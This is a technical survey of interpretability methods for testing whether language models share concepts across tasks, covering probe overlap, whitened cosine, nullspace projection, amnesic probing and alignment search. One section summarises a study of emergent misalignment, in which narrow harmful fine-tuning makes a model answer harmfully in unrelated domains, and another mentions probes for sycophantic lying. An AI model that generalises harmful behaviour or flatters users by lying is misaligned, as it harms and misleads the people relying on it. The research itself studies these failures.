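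The shape was inherited in 81% of 1,330 tests and owned in the other 19%. The tests aren't independent, since they include the same quantities at several layers and with different preprocessing. None of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries were owned. One of the owned shapes was for the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J's twentieth layer, where the evidence for it nearly doubled after the researchers removed the subspaces for both digits.

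The 81% may overstate how often a quantity lacks a representation of its own. A shape counts as inherited if the evidence for it weakens at all, even if it is still the best explanation of what remains. Removing the related subspaces can also delete directions that belong to the quantity itself. But a shape may wrongly count as owned if the list omits a relevant quantity. Ownership had little to do with whether the network used a shape, since intervening on the shape clearly affected the output in 41% of owned cases and 42% of inherited ones.

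We can adapt this test to compare rowspaces. Before looking at the overlap, we list the quantities that both tasks might depend on. We then train probes for these quantities, remove their rowspaces from the activations, retrain the probes for tasks A and B, and measure the overlap again. In the a + b and a + c example, removing the axis for a leaves the probes (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. Any overlap that remains needs another explanation, but a drop to zero is weaker evidence because the removal may also have deleted part of a common concept.

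### Generic directions

Some overlap comes from features that look much the same in every task, such as whether a text is formal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) encountered this problem while studying why a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples can become harmful in unrelated areas. Nadaf hypothesized that the model already has similar representations of the kind of person speaking across subjects, so training on one subject affects the others.

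To find this representation, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf computed these differences for 12 pairs of prompts in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four main directions in each domain. For two controls, Nadaf repeated the procedure with prompts that differed in writing style or in topic.

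The persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 between domains, about 657 times the 4/5120 ≈ 0.0008 expected for random subspaces. But the average overlap was 0.455 for topic and 0.801 for style. If higher overlap were stronger evidence of a common concept, there would be much stronger evidence for a shared concept of writing style than for a shared persona.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Nadaf used a single pair of formal and casual prompts in every domain, which made the style subspaces almost identical by design. Using 12 different style contrasts removed this advantage, but style still had the highest overlap. Nadaf's explanation is that the difference between formal and casual writing is much the same in medicine as in code, so the style directions barely change between domains. The overlap score therefore can't show whether the persona directions are just style directions.

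Nadaf instead relies on containment, which the paper measures by combining the four domains' subspaces into one eight-dimensional core for each type of contrast and computing the overlap between the cores. The persona core overlaps the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097. About 82% of the persona core therefore lies outside the style core, which is difficult to explain if persona is only a matter of style. The two cores aren't independent, though, since random eight-dimensional subspaces would overlap by only about 0.0016.

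The same test works for probes. If the probes for correct answers in arithmetic and trivia overlap, we can train new probes for properties such as text length, formality and answer format, and measure how much of the overlap lies in the new probes' rowspaces. The test only covers the properties we choose. Nadaf notes that different persona or style prompts could produce different subspaces and change the result.

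A persona subspace could be shared between domains and distinct from style without affecting what the model does, so Nadaf also used interventions. Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. However, removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour in the training data. The directions matter for harmful behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show whether removing them eliminated a general harmful persona or the model's ability to represent bad characters at all.

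### One direction with several meanings

Two directions can match perfectly without representing a common concept, because a network can use different parts of the same line for different things. A small text classifier made for an interpretability puzzle does this with two unrelated features. It predicts eight properties of a short text, including whether the text mentions food and whether it mentions a country. For seven of them, a linear probe on a 64-dimensional layer has an AUROC of at least 0.995. For countries, the linear probe's AUROC is 0.49, about chance, but a small nonlinear probe reaches 0.99.

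The network stores both features on nearly the same axis. If the projection onto the axis is positive, the text mentions food. If the projection is close to zero, the text mentions a country. Suppose four texts have projections of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The last two mention food and the middle two mention a country. A linear probe on this axis can rank the texts only in increasing or decreasing order of projection, so it separates the food texts perfectly but has an AUROC of 0.5 for countries. The squared projections are 4, 0.25, 0.25 and 4, which separate the country texts perfectly.

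In the real puzzle network, the squared projection onto the food probe's direction predicts countries with an AUROC of 0.98. The labels aren't correlated, since all four combinations of food and country are almost equally common. A probe that can use squares and products of the coordinates relies mainly on one axis to detect countries, and that axis has a cosine of 0.87 with the food direction. The overlap between the two directions is 0.87² ≈ 0.76, compared with 1/64 ≈ 0.016 for random directions.

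This example matters most for methods that use nonlinear classifiers, such as the subspaces of Hernandez and Andreas. Food's rowspace appears to contain nearly all the information about countries when measured with a nonlinear classifier, but none when measured with a linear probe, so using both would reveal the difference. The puzzle shows that unrelated features can be stored in this way, but not how often language models do so.

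*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives an example with steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its output. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, such as writing responses with a negative sentiment. Each task requires scaling the vector by a different amount, and each scaled vector affects only its own task. The four scaled vectors lie on the same line, so their overlap is 1 even though their effects differ.

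In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. These results contradict the ideas, often associated with the linear representation hypothesis, that a vector's length reflects a concept's intensity and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. The second result is also a problem for rowspaces with several dimensions, because two tasks could both use the same plane while different combinations of its directions have unrelated effects.

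One objection is that the vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt searched specifically for vectors with these effects. Hewitt replies that the alternatives, such as differences between average activations, are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. Even so, the experiments show only that such vectors exist. They don't show that ordinary probes tend to find them, or that the model's activations reach all four strengths on normal text. They also measure the effects of adding a vector, whereas a probe only reads activations.

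Much evidence also supports the linear hypothesis. Hewitt acknowledges that linear probes and steering often work well, that networks have a surprising amount of linear structure, and that some directions may be truly linear. A formal definition of a natural direction might rule out these counterexamples. Hewitt objects to relying on linearity as a general rule, especially in safety work. The close link that Ying and colleagues found between whitened cosine and transfer suggests that linearity can still be a useful approximation for comparing probes.

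Individual neurons may also be more orderly than many researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so one neuron can have two main functions. A rowspace comparison ignores sign, so it can't tell the two sides apart.

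We can test for such cases by grouping the examples from both tasks by position along the shared direction and plotting how often each label occurs in each group. If the direction represents one concept, both labels should become steadily more common towards the same end, or towards opposite ends if one label is the reverse of the other. In the puzzle network, food labels would become more common from one end to the other, while country labels would be most common in the middle. For a rowspace with several dimensions, we can do the same along several directions, including diagonal ones, since a pair of directions may have a meaning that neither has alone.

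## A common concept with little overlap

A low overlap score doesn't show that a network represents two tasks separately. The angle between two probes depends on the coordinates of the activations, and noise can pull a probe's weights away from the direction in which its classes differ. Two probes can also be almost perpendicular because they rely on different copies of the same concept.

### Two copies of one concept

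Suppose a network writes a concept c, which is either 1 or −1, to two coordinates of its activations, each with independent, normally distributed noise. In task A's data, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. In task B's data, the two standard deviations are swapped.

The best linear probe weights each copy by 1 divided by its noise variance. For task A this gives (1/0.25, 1/4) = (4, 0.25), and for task B it gives (0.25, 4). The cosine between these two weight vectors is 2/16.06 ≈ 0.12, so they are about 83 degrees apart.

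On its own data, task A's probe gives a score of 4.25c plus noise with a standard deviation of √(16·0.25 + 0.0625·4) ≈ 2.06. The signal is 2.06 standard deviations from the threshold, so the probe is right 98% of the time. On task B's data, the signal is the same but the noise has a standard deviation of about 8, so accuracy falls to 70%. Task B's probe is likewise right 98% of the time on its own data and 70% of the time on task A's.

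Both probes read c, even though the small cosine and poor transfer suggest two mostly separate representations. Each probe relies on the copy of c that is less noisy in its own data.

The whitened cosine is less misleading. Calculated with task B's data, it is 0.52. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive formulas for its close link with transfer. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores when we apply task A's probe to task B's data, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Let z be the same ratio for task B's own best probe. If the classes are equally common and the scores are normally distributed, then

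AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and whitened cosine = (s/z)·√((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the example, s = 1.06 and z = 4.12, so the AUROC is 0.77. The ordinary angle between the weights appears in neither formula.

Ying and colleagues tested this on three language models and 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. The whitened cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The relationship weakens if one class is much more common than the other. It is also weaker for probes that use the difference between class averages, where the whitened cosine explained 79%.

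Steering vectors that point in different directions can also have almost the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) took vectors that change traits such as the formality or politeness of a model's answers and added a random perpendicular unit vector to each. On 100 test prompts, the effects of the original and altered vectors differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model, which the paper counts as negligible.

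### Training one probe on several tasks

We can look for a shared concept more directly by training a single probe on the pooled data from both tasks. In the example, the two tasks mirror each other, so the pooled probe has equal weights, (1, 1). Its signal is 2c and its noise has a standard deviation of √4.25 ≈ 2.06 in either task, so it is about 83% accurate on both. Task A's probe is 98% accurate on task A and 70% on task B, so the pooled probe is no better on average, but its lowest accuracy is higher. No other direction is more accurate than the pooled probe on both tasks.

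A pooled probe can also succeed when the tasks share nothing. Suppose the first coordinate represents only task A's label and the second only task B's. Each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and in the other task's data it contains only this noise. The pooled probe is again (1, 1), which here is the sum of two unrelated directions. Its signal is now 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, so it is 92% accurate on both tasks, higher than in the example with a shared concept.

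We can see the difference by testing each probe on the other task. The separate probes are now (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each performs at chance on the other task. With more tasks, we can train a pooled probe on all but one and test it on the one left out, as Chandok and Park did with their annotation tasks. If the pooled probe is only a sum of task-specific directions, we shouldn't expect it to work on a new task.

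Ying and colleagues' study of truthfulness in Llama 3.3 70B is a real example of pooling. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lying, including changing an answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the domains did about as well in each domain as the best individual probe.

They then applied iterative nullspace projection to the pooled data and found five perpendicular directions that each separated truth from falsehood in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about insider trading. Probes for two domains could therefore use different directions from this set and have no overlap, even though each direction works in both domains.

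Ying and colleagues suggest that these directions may still be sums of domain-specific ones, because the pooled training data included every domain they tested. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general direction weakened it. However, using only factual questions favours directions learned from factual statements.

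### The same structure in different subspaces

Two tasks may also use different subspaces but arrange information within them in the same way. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for this in hierarchies from five domains: locations (such as Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia), people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

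For each domain and level, they approximated part of the model's computation with a linear map from the activation for a child, such as "Osaka", to the activation for its parent, "Japan". They applied an approximate inverse of this map to each parent to get a direction for it. To classify a new child, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. They also tested whether the directions affect the model's predictions. For example, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris", added the direction for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

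In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy within a domain ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations, and between 35% and 67% of the edits worked. Across the four models studied, maps of about 150 to 250 dimensions performed best, in activations with thousands of dimensions.

When Sakata and colleagues used a map from one domain in another, accuracy often stayed fairly high. But far fewer edits worked, and for some pairs of domains almost none did. The overlap between the maps' input subspaces also fell. They conclude that each domain has a largely separate subspace for hierarchy.

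They used persistent homology to compare how the parent directions are arranged within these subspaces. This method grows a ball around each point and records the ball sizes at which clusters merge and holes appear or close. The distance between two sets of points is small if these events happen at similar sizes, regardless of where the points lie in activation space. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

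This supports a similar structure, but some of the difference may come from how the points were processed. The points for the hierarchical domains were averaged directions produced by the fitted maps, while those for the ordinary nouns were raw activations. Categories without a hierarchy, processed in the same way as the hierarchical domains, would be a better control.

Similar shapes could also arise without a shared concept of hierarchy. Countries and animals both form trees, so a network that represents each domain accurately might give both a tree-like arrangement without using information from one in the other.

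### Fitting a map between two subspaces

If we can match points in one subspace with points in the other, we can test for similar structure by fitting a map between them. For tasks with the same set of labels, the points might be each task's average activation for each label. Let the rows of X be the points from task A, and the rows of Y the matching points from task B. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation R, possibly with a reflection, that minimises ‖XR − Y‖. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that this requires both sets of points to have the same number of dimensions.

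A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so if one fits well, the two sets of points have the same shape, although they may lie in perpendicular subspaces. The test is uninformative for a pair of two-class tasks, because after centring, each task has two opposite points on a line, and we can always rotate one line onto another.

A general linear map can stretch and shear as well as rotate, so it fits more easily. The centred averages of K classes usually span K − 1 dimensions, and a linear map can send K − 1 independent vectors to any K − 1 vectors. It could therefore perfectly match the class averages of two unrelated 16-class tasks.

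The remedy is to fit the map on some points and test it on others. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) did this with language models that had each been trained on a different language. The test was to take a sentence's activation in one model and find its translation among the activations in another. This succeeded 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time with a rotation, so comparing the activations directly would have missed almost all of the similarity. More flexible maps landed closer to the target activations on average but found fewer correct matches.

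*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also tests the effect on the model's output. It uses a vector for each word, derived from how small changes to an activation affect the model's predictions. The researchers fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to move the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. They then checked the side effects of steering with these vectors. For example, steering towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburetor".

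In the middle layers, the side effects of the rotated vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vectors. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, and a control with shuffled words had a correlation at or below zero. The small gap between the rotation and the unrestricted map suggests that the two models' vectors differ mostly by a rotation.

Nonlinear maps can find similarity almost anywhere. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied maps that match a network's activations to the variables of a simple algorithm. To test a map, they replace the part of an activation that supposedly represents a variable with the same part from another input, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any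 algorithm. In one experiment, their maps passed the test 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

Even a map that passes a test of behaviour may miss differences between two representations. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) discusses maps that feed one network's activations into the later layers of another. Such a map only has to produce a few activations that lead to the right outputs. It can therefore ignore much of the normal variation in the second network, so its success doesn't show that the two networks do the task in the same way.

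The choice of layers can also inflate the result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for network width and for searching over many pairs of layers. Most of the apparent similarity in overall geometry disappeared, but the similarity in which examples are close neighbours remained. When comparing tasks, we should therefore shuffle the matching between points and repeat the whole procedure, including the search over layers.

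### Curved representations

Linear probes can also miss a variable that two tasks share if the network represents it along a curve. Suppose a network represents the months as 12 evenly spaced points on a circle. Task A is to tell summer from winter, and task B is to tell spring from autumn. If summer and winter are at the top and bottom of the circle, spring and autumn are at the sides, so the probes are perpendicular. Transfer is also at chance, because spring and autumn months have the same heights on the circle. But both tasks depend on one variable, the month. A probe trained to predict the month would find the plane that contains both directions.

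*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. One probe detected whether a chain of arithmetic steps already contained an error, and another, the time probe, distinguished immediate from long-term options. At six selected layers, the cosines between the two probes ranged from −0.05 to 0.09, and none differed significantly from the results with shuffled labels. Yet the time probe predicted errors with a score of 0.73 at layer 10 and 0.57 to 0.65 at layers 19 to 25, where 0.5 is chance. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the two representations overlap on a curved surface but not along any single linear direction.

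The transfer result can be explained without a curve. The time probe gives each activation a single score, and a threshold on this score predicts errors better than chance, so the probe's direction contains some information about errors. As in the earlier examples, perpendicular probes can have correlated scores when the activations vary together along both directions. The whitened cosine on the error data would be a useful check.

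A step's position may also explain some of the transfer. An error stays in the chain once it occurs, so later steps are more likely to count as errors. The dataset contained chains with no error, with an error at the first step, and with an error at the second step. If these are equally common and each chain has three steps, the rule "every step after the first is an error" correctly labels 80% of the error steps and 50% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. The time probe could therefore score above chance by detecting position. As with other confounds, shuffling the error labels wouldn't reveal this.

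In the other direction, the error probe scored exactly 0.500 on the time task at five of the six layers. A probe gets this score if it puts every example in the same class, which can easily happen when the two datasets contain very different texts. AUROC would show whether the error probe contains any information about time.

### Directions built from shared parts

Many separate directions can also come from a few common parts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for such parts in OthelloGPT, a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had found that linear probes can read the whole board from the model's activations. Each of the 64 squares is empty, occupied by the current player or occupied by the opponent, so the probes have 64 × 3 = 192 directions. Lee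 and colleagues call these states colours.

Their new probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each colour. It also learns a linear map that turns an activation h into a matrix B. The score for colour c on square s is

score = rₛᵀ B f_c.

Because B depends linearly on h, this score is still the dot product of h with a fixed direction. But all 192 directions are now computed from 64 square vectors, three colour vectors and one map.

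Comparing the probes of two squares can miss what they have in common. The direction for colour c on square s corresponds to the matrix rₛf_cᵀ, where rₛ is the square vector and f_c is the colour vector. The dot product of this matrix with the one for the same colour on square t is (rₛ·rₜ)(f_c·f_c). This is zero if the two square vectors are perpendicular, even though the colour vector is the same.

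With 52 dimensions for squares and two for colours, the new probe was 99% accurate and used 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. The directions calculated from its parts also closely matched those of the separately trained linear probes. This could simply mean that the 192 directions span fewer than 192 dimensions, so Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probes with a singular value decomposition. The compressed probes were only 85% accurate with the same number of parameters as the new probe.

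High accuracy alone is weak evidence about OthelloGPT, because the same kind of probe also reached 99% on artificial activations made by adding a random vector for each square and colour. The square vectors are better evidence. In OthelloGPT, about 60% of each square vector's nearest neighbours belonged to adjacent squares on the board. The distances between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the artificial activations.

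Changing the colour of a square in the matrix B also changed the model's predicted moves almost exactly as the rules of Othello require. However, interventions with ordinary linear probes worked about as well, so the result of changing B doesn't show that the model separates squares from colours, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### The same concept in different question formats

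The format of a question can affect a representation more than its content. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied how four Llama and Qwen models infer a relation from examples in the prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small", for instance, the model should answer with an opposite. They tested seven relations in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

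They first looked for attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that help produce the answer. They scrambled the examples in a prompt, restored one head's output from an intact prompt, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the outputs of the most effective heads is called a function vector.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. But within one type of question, the vectors had an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B, even though they covered different relations.

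Even with these cosines, each relation could have a component that is shared across formats. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part with length 3 and a relation part with length 1, and all the different parts are perpendicular. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.90. The same relation in two formats has a cosine of only 1/10 = 0.10, even though its relation part is identical in both. A probe that distinguishes relations within one format would not use the format part, since it is the same for every example. We could test for such a component by subtracting each format's average vector before calculating the cosines.

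Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose outputs are similar for prompts that use the same relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but were not fully independent of format. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), found an average similarity of 0.8 between concept vectors for the same relation in different languages, and 0.7 when the format changed to multiple choice.

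In all four models, none of the five best heads for function vectors were among the five best for concept vectors.

The vectors also had different effects. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations from English to French, and the final word was "salty". In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vector for opposites from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French questions mostly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

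But concept vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Restoring a head's output using a prompt in a different format again picked out the heads used for function vectors, not those used for concept vectors. Restoring outputs from multiple-choice prompts in open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. These heads can therefore carry useful information between formats even though their vectors are nearly perpendicular.

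### Are these common concepts?

A common concept has to be a single variable that the network uses in several tasks, so the example with two copies of c may or may not qualify. If later layers combine the copies in both tasks, it is reasonable to call c one concept. If task A uses only the first copy and task B uses only the second, the network has two variables that happen to have the same value. The probes would be the same in both cases.

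"Shared structure" is a more accurate name for the hierarchies. Most edits fail when the map comes from another domain, so there is little evidence that the model uses one variable for hierarchy everywhere. Colour in Othello is a better candidate for a single variable because the same three colour vectors work for all 64 squares, but it isn't known whether OthelloGPT itself uses these shared vectors.

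Concept vectors come closest to representing the same thing in every format, but they don't seem to produce the answers on their own. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind concept vectors may detect the relation while the heads behind function vectors apply it, or that the concept-vector heads may be a backup that normally has little effect. If detecting the relation contributes to the answer in every format, the relation would be a common concept even though the function vectors differ between formats. If the concept vectors are only a backup, the case for a common concept is much weaker.

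Requiring a single direction for every format may also be too strict. A network could represent opposites differently in two formats but convert between them by the same rule it uses for plurals and past tenses. We could test this by fitting a map between formats on some relations and using it to predict the vectors for others. Seven relations are too few for this test, because holding one out leaves six pairs of vectors, and six pairs leave a map almost entirely undetermined in a space with thousands of dimensions.

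## Testing whether the model uses the shared subspace

When a network stores two copies of a concept, as in the earlier example, whether they count as one concept depends on which copies the later layers use. Probes on stored activations can't show this. Suppose we keep the first 20 layers of a network and change the rest so that they ignore the first copy. The activations at layer 20 stay the same, so every overlap score and probe accuracy at that layer does too, even though the network no longer uses that copy. To find out which copies the later layers use, we have to change the activation and run those layers on it.

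### Removing and swapping

Let P be the matrix that projects onto the shared subspace. In a removal test, we replace the activation h with h − Ph at one layer, run the rest of the network, and measure its accuracy on both tasks. If the model uses the subspace in both tasks, both accuracies should fall more than when we remove random subspaces. This test measures the accuracy of the model's own answers, whereas the removal test on stored activations measures the accuracy of a new probe.

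In a swap test, we run the model on two inputs, o and c, and replace the activation for o with

h = h_o + P(h_c − h_o).

The swap takes the part inside the subspace from c and everything else from o. If the subspace represents a country, swapping France for China should change the model's answer from Paris to Beijing when we ask for the capital, and from French to Chinese when we ask for the language. Swapping lets us check for a particular new answer, whereas removing the subspace only lets us check whether the answers get worse, which many kinds of damage could cause.

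A subspace with several dimensions could pass both tests and still contain two separate variables, one for each task. A stricter test takes c from task A and o from task B. The model can then give the predicted answer only if it can use in task B the information it stored in task A.

Failing this stricter test is weaker evidence than passing it. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) transplanted parts of activations between two domains, with inconsistent results for one of the parts. The domains had similar structure in different coordinates, and the transplants worked better after the researchers aligned the two domains' subspaces, fitting the alignment on 70% of the data and testing on the rest.

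### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's activations just before its word-prediction layer. They used INLP to find the directions for each property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any directions were removed, because the word was visible in the input. Removing 264 directions for broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced this to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 90%. But removing the directions that mark the start of a phrase didn't reduce accuracy, even though a probe could detect phrase starts with 85% accuracy (always guessing the more common label gives 59%). Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information only in earlier layers.

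Across six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with the damage caused by removing the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a probe can easily decode a property that later layers don't need.

INLP can also remove a great deal besides the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared INLP with two alternatives. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all the others. LEACE also makes the class averages equal, but with the smallest possible average change to the activations. Once the class averages are equal, a least-squares probe on the same data is no more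 accurate than one that ignores the activations.

The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the result for the same number of random directions in brackets.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
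| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results don't show whether BERT uses them. INLP used 779 and 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions, which left almost nothing of the activation. Mean projection and LEACE used between 12 and 45 directions, and both did more damage than random removal for all three properties.

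As a further control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the removed property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. This should restore accuracy if the removal destroyed only that property. For grammatical relations, accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP. The test somewhat overstates the recovery, because Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels raises accuracy by three or four points even when nothing has been removed from the activations.

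### Why deleting one probe direction proves little

In the small models that track brackets and strings of bits, Jiang tested whether a small drop in accuracy after deleting only the probe's own direction is evidence that the model doesn't use the label, as many researchers assume. On two tasks, tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones and tracking the order of three shuffled items, deleting the probe's direction removed at most 4.9% of the model's accuracy above chance. Deleting the full INLP subspace removed 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%.

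A large drop in accuracy can also be misleading. In the bracket task, deleting one direction removed close to a third of the models' above-chance accuracy, even though the nesting depth was still fully decodable.

A small drop can also occur because the activations barely vary along the deleted direction, so that variance is worth checking first. In one pretrained model, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting it barely changed them. The choice of layer also matters. In Pythia-160M, the probe for nesting depth was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

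INLP often reached its limit on the number of directions before it had erased the label. Jiang allowed up to 100 directions in activations of length 128, and runs reached this limit in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and architecture. For two larger pretrained models, with 768 dimensions and a limit of 256 directions, the accuracy of new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. Even so, these partial erasures removed 71% and 89% of the two models' accuracy above chance on the odd-or-even task, compared with about 2% and 1% for random subspaces.

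The random control becomes uninformative when the subspace is very large. In the bracket task, the small models lost 31% to 64% of their accuracy above chance when 100 random directions were removed. Removing 32 directions gave a clearer comparison for some architectures. The transformer lost 83% with probe directions and 4% with random ones. The LSTM, an older type of network, lost 57% with probe directions and 28% with random ones.

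Mean projection might need to delete fewer directions. In the earlier example with activations (y, y), deleting the coordinate that the probe read left a second copy of the label. But the class averages differ along (1, 1), and deleting this direction leaves (0, 0). Deleting the single direction between the class averages, rather than the direction of the probe's weights, is therefore enough to stop linear probes from recovering a two-class label. This makes the activation patterns described earlier a better choice than the rowspace for a removal test.

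In one run of a Mamba model on the odd-or-even task, removing 23 directions with INLP reduced the accuracy of new probes to 51%, but the model still solved the task as well as before. This was the model's last layer, so if the output layer is linear, as is usual, INLP must have missed some linearly decodable information. The same may have happened in the study by Rozanova and colleagues. If the output layer isn't linear, the information may have survived in a nonlinear form.

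### Distributed alignment search

A probe's subspace may not be the one the model uses, so distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a subspace from the effects of swaps. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable and specify how the answer should depend on it.
2. Collect pairs of inputs with different values of the variable, and work out the answer that each swap should produce.
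3. Swap the contents of a k-dimensional subspace between the two activations and compare the model's output with the predicted answer.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to bring the two closer, without changing the network's weights, and repeat.
5. Measure how often swaps produce the predicted answer on new pairs. This is called interchange intervention accuracy.

For example, suppose the variable is the starting month. If we copy it from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer "December", which is two months after October.

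To test whether task B uses the subspace learned on task A, we keep that subspace fixed and swap the activations within it between pairs of task B inputs. We compare this with swaps in a subspace trained on task B, which show how well swapping can work on that task, and with swaps in random subspaces, which show how often it works by chance.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) applied this idea to grammar. In "what did she eat?", "what" is the object of "eat", so there is a gap after the verb where the object would normally be. The researchers learned a subspace for this relationship in one construction and found strong transfer across the others they tested, such as "it was the cake that she ate". According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which summarises the study, frequent constructions such as questions transferred to rarer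 ones, and effects were stronger when the two sentences' subjects were both animate or both inanimate. The subspaces therefore seem to contain some information about the words as well as the shared grammar.

DAS can fit accidental features of the training pairs, although it is less flexible than the nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues showed can match any network to any algorithm. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) therefore reports only how far the effect of a learned subspace exceeds that of random subspaces and a baseline for effects that don't depend on the proposed mechanism. It also tests whether the subspace transfers to other types of input.

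DAS can fail even with a large subspace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carried digit in addition problems. The learned subspaces covered about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, but swaps gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% of new problems in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The carry may not have been represented at that point in the network, or the search may have missed it.

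### Editing the board in variants of Othello

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on moves from two board games at once to check whether a probe for one game can also be used to make edits in the other. For most of the models, one game was ordinary Othello, in which a player flips the opponent's pieces by trapping them between two of the player's own. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped pieces flip. In another, the trapped pieces disappear, and the starting position and legal moves also differ.

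For each game, they trained linear probes to read the state of each square, as earlier researchers had done with OthelloGPT. The probe directions for ordinary Othello had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those for the first variant in most layers, and about 0.67 with those for the second.

They then edited the model's internal representation of the board. To change a square, they added five times the probe's vector for the new state to the activation at all eight layers. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. In both variants, the vectors from ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as the variant's own vectors.

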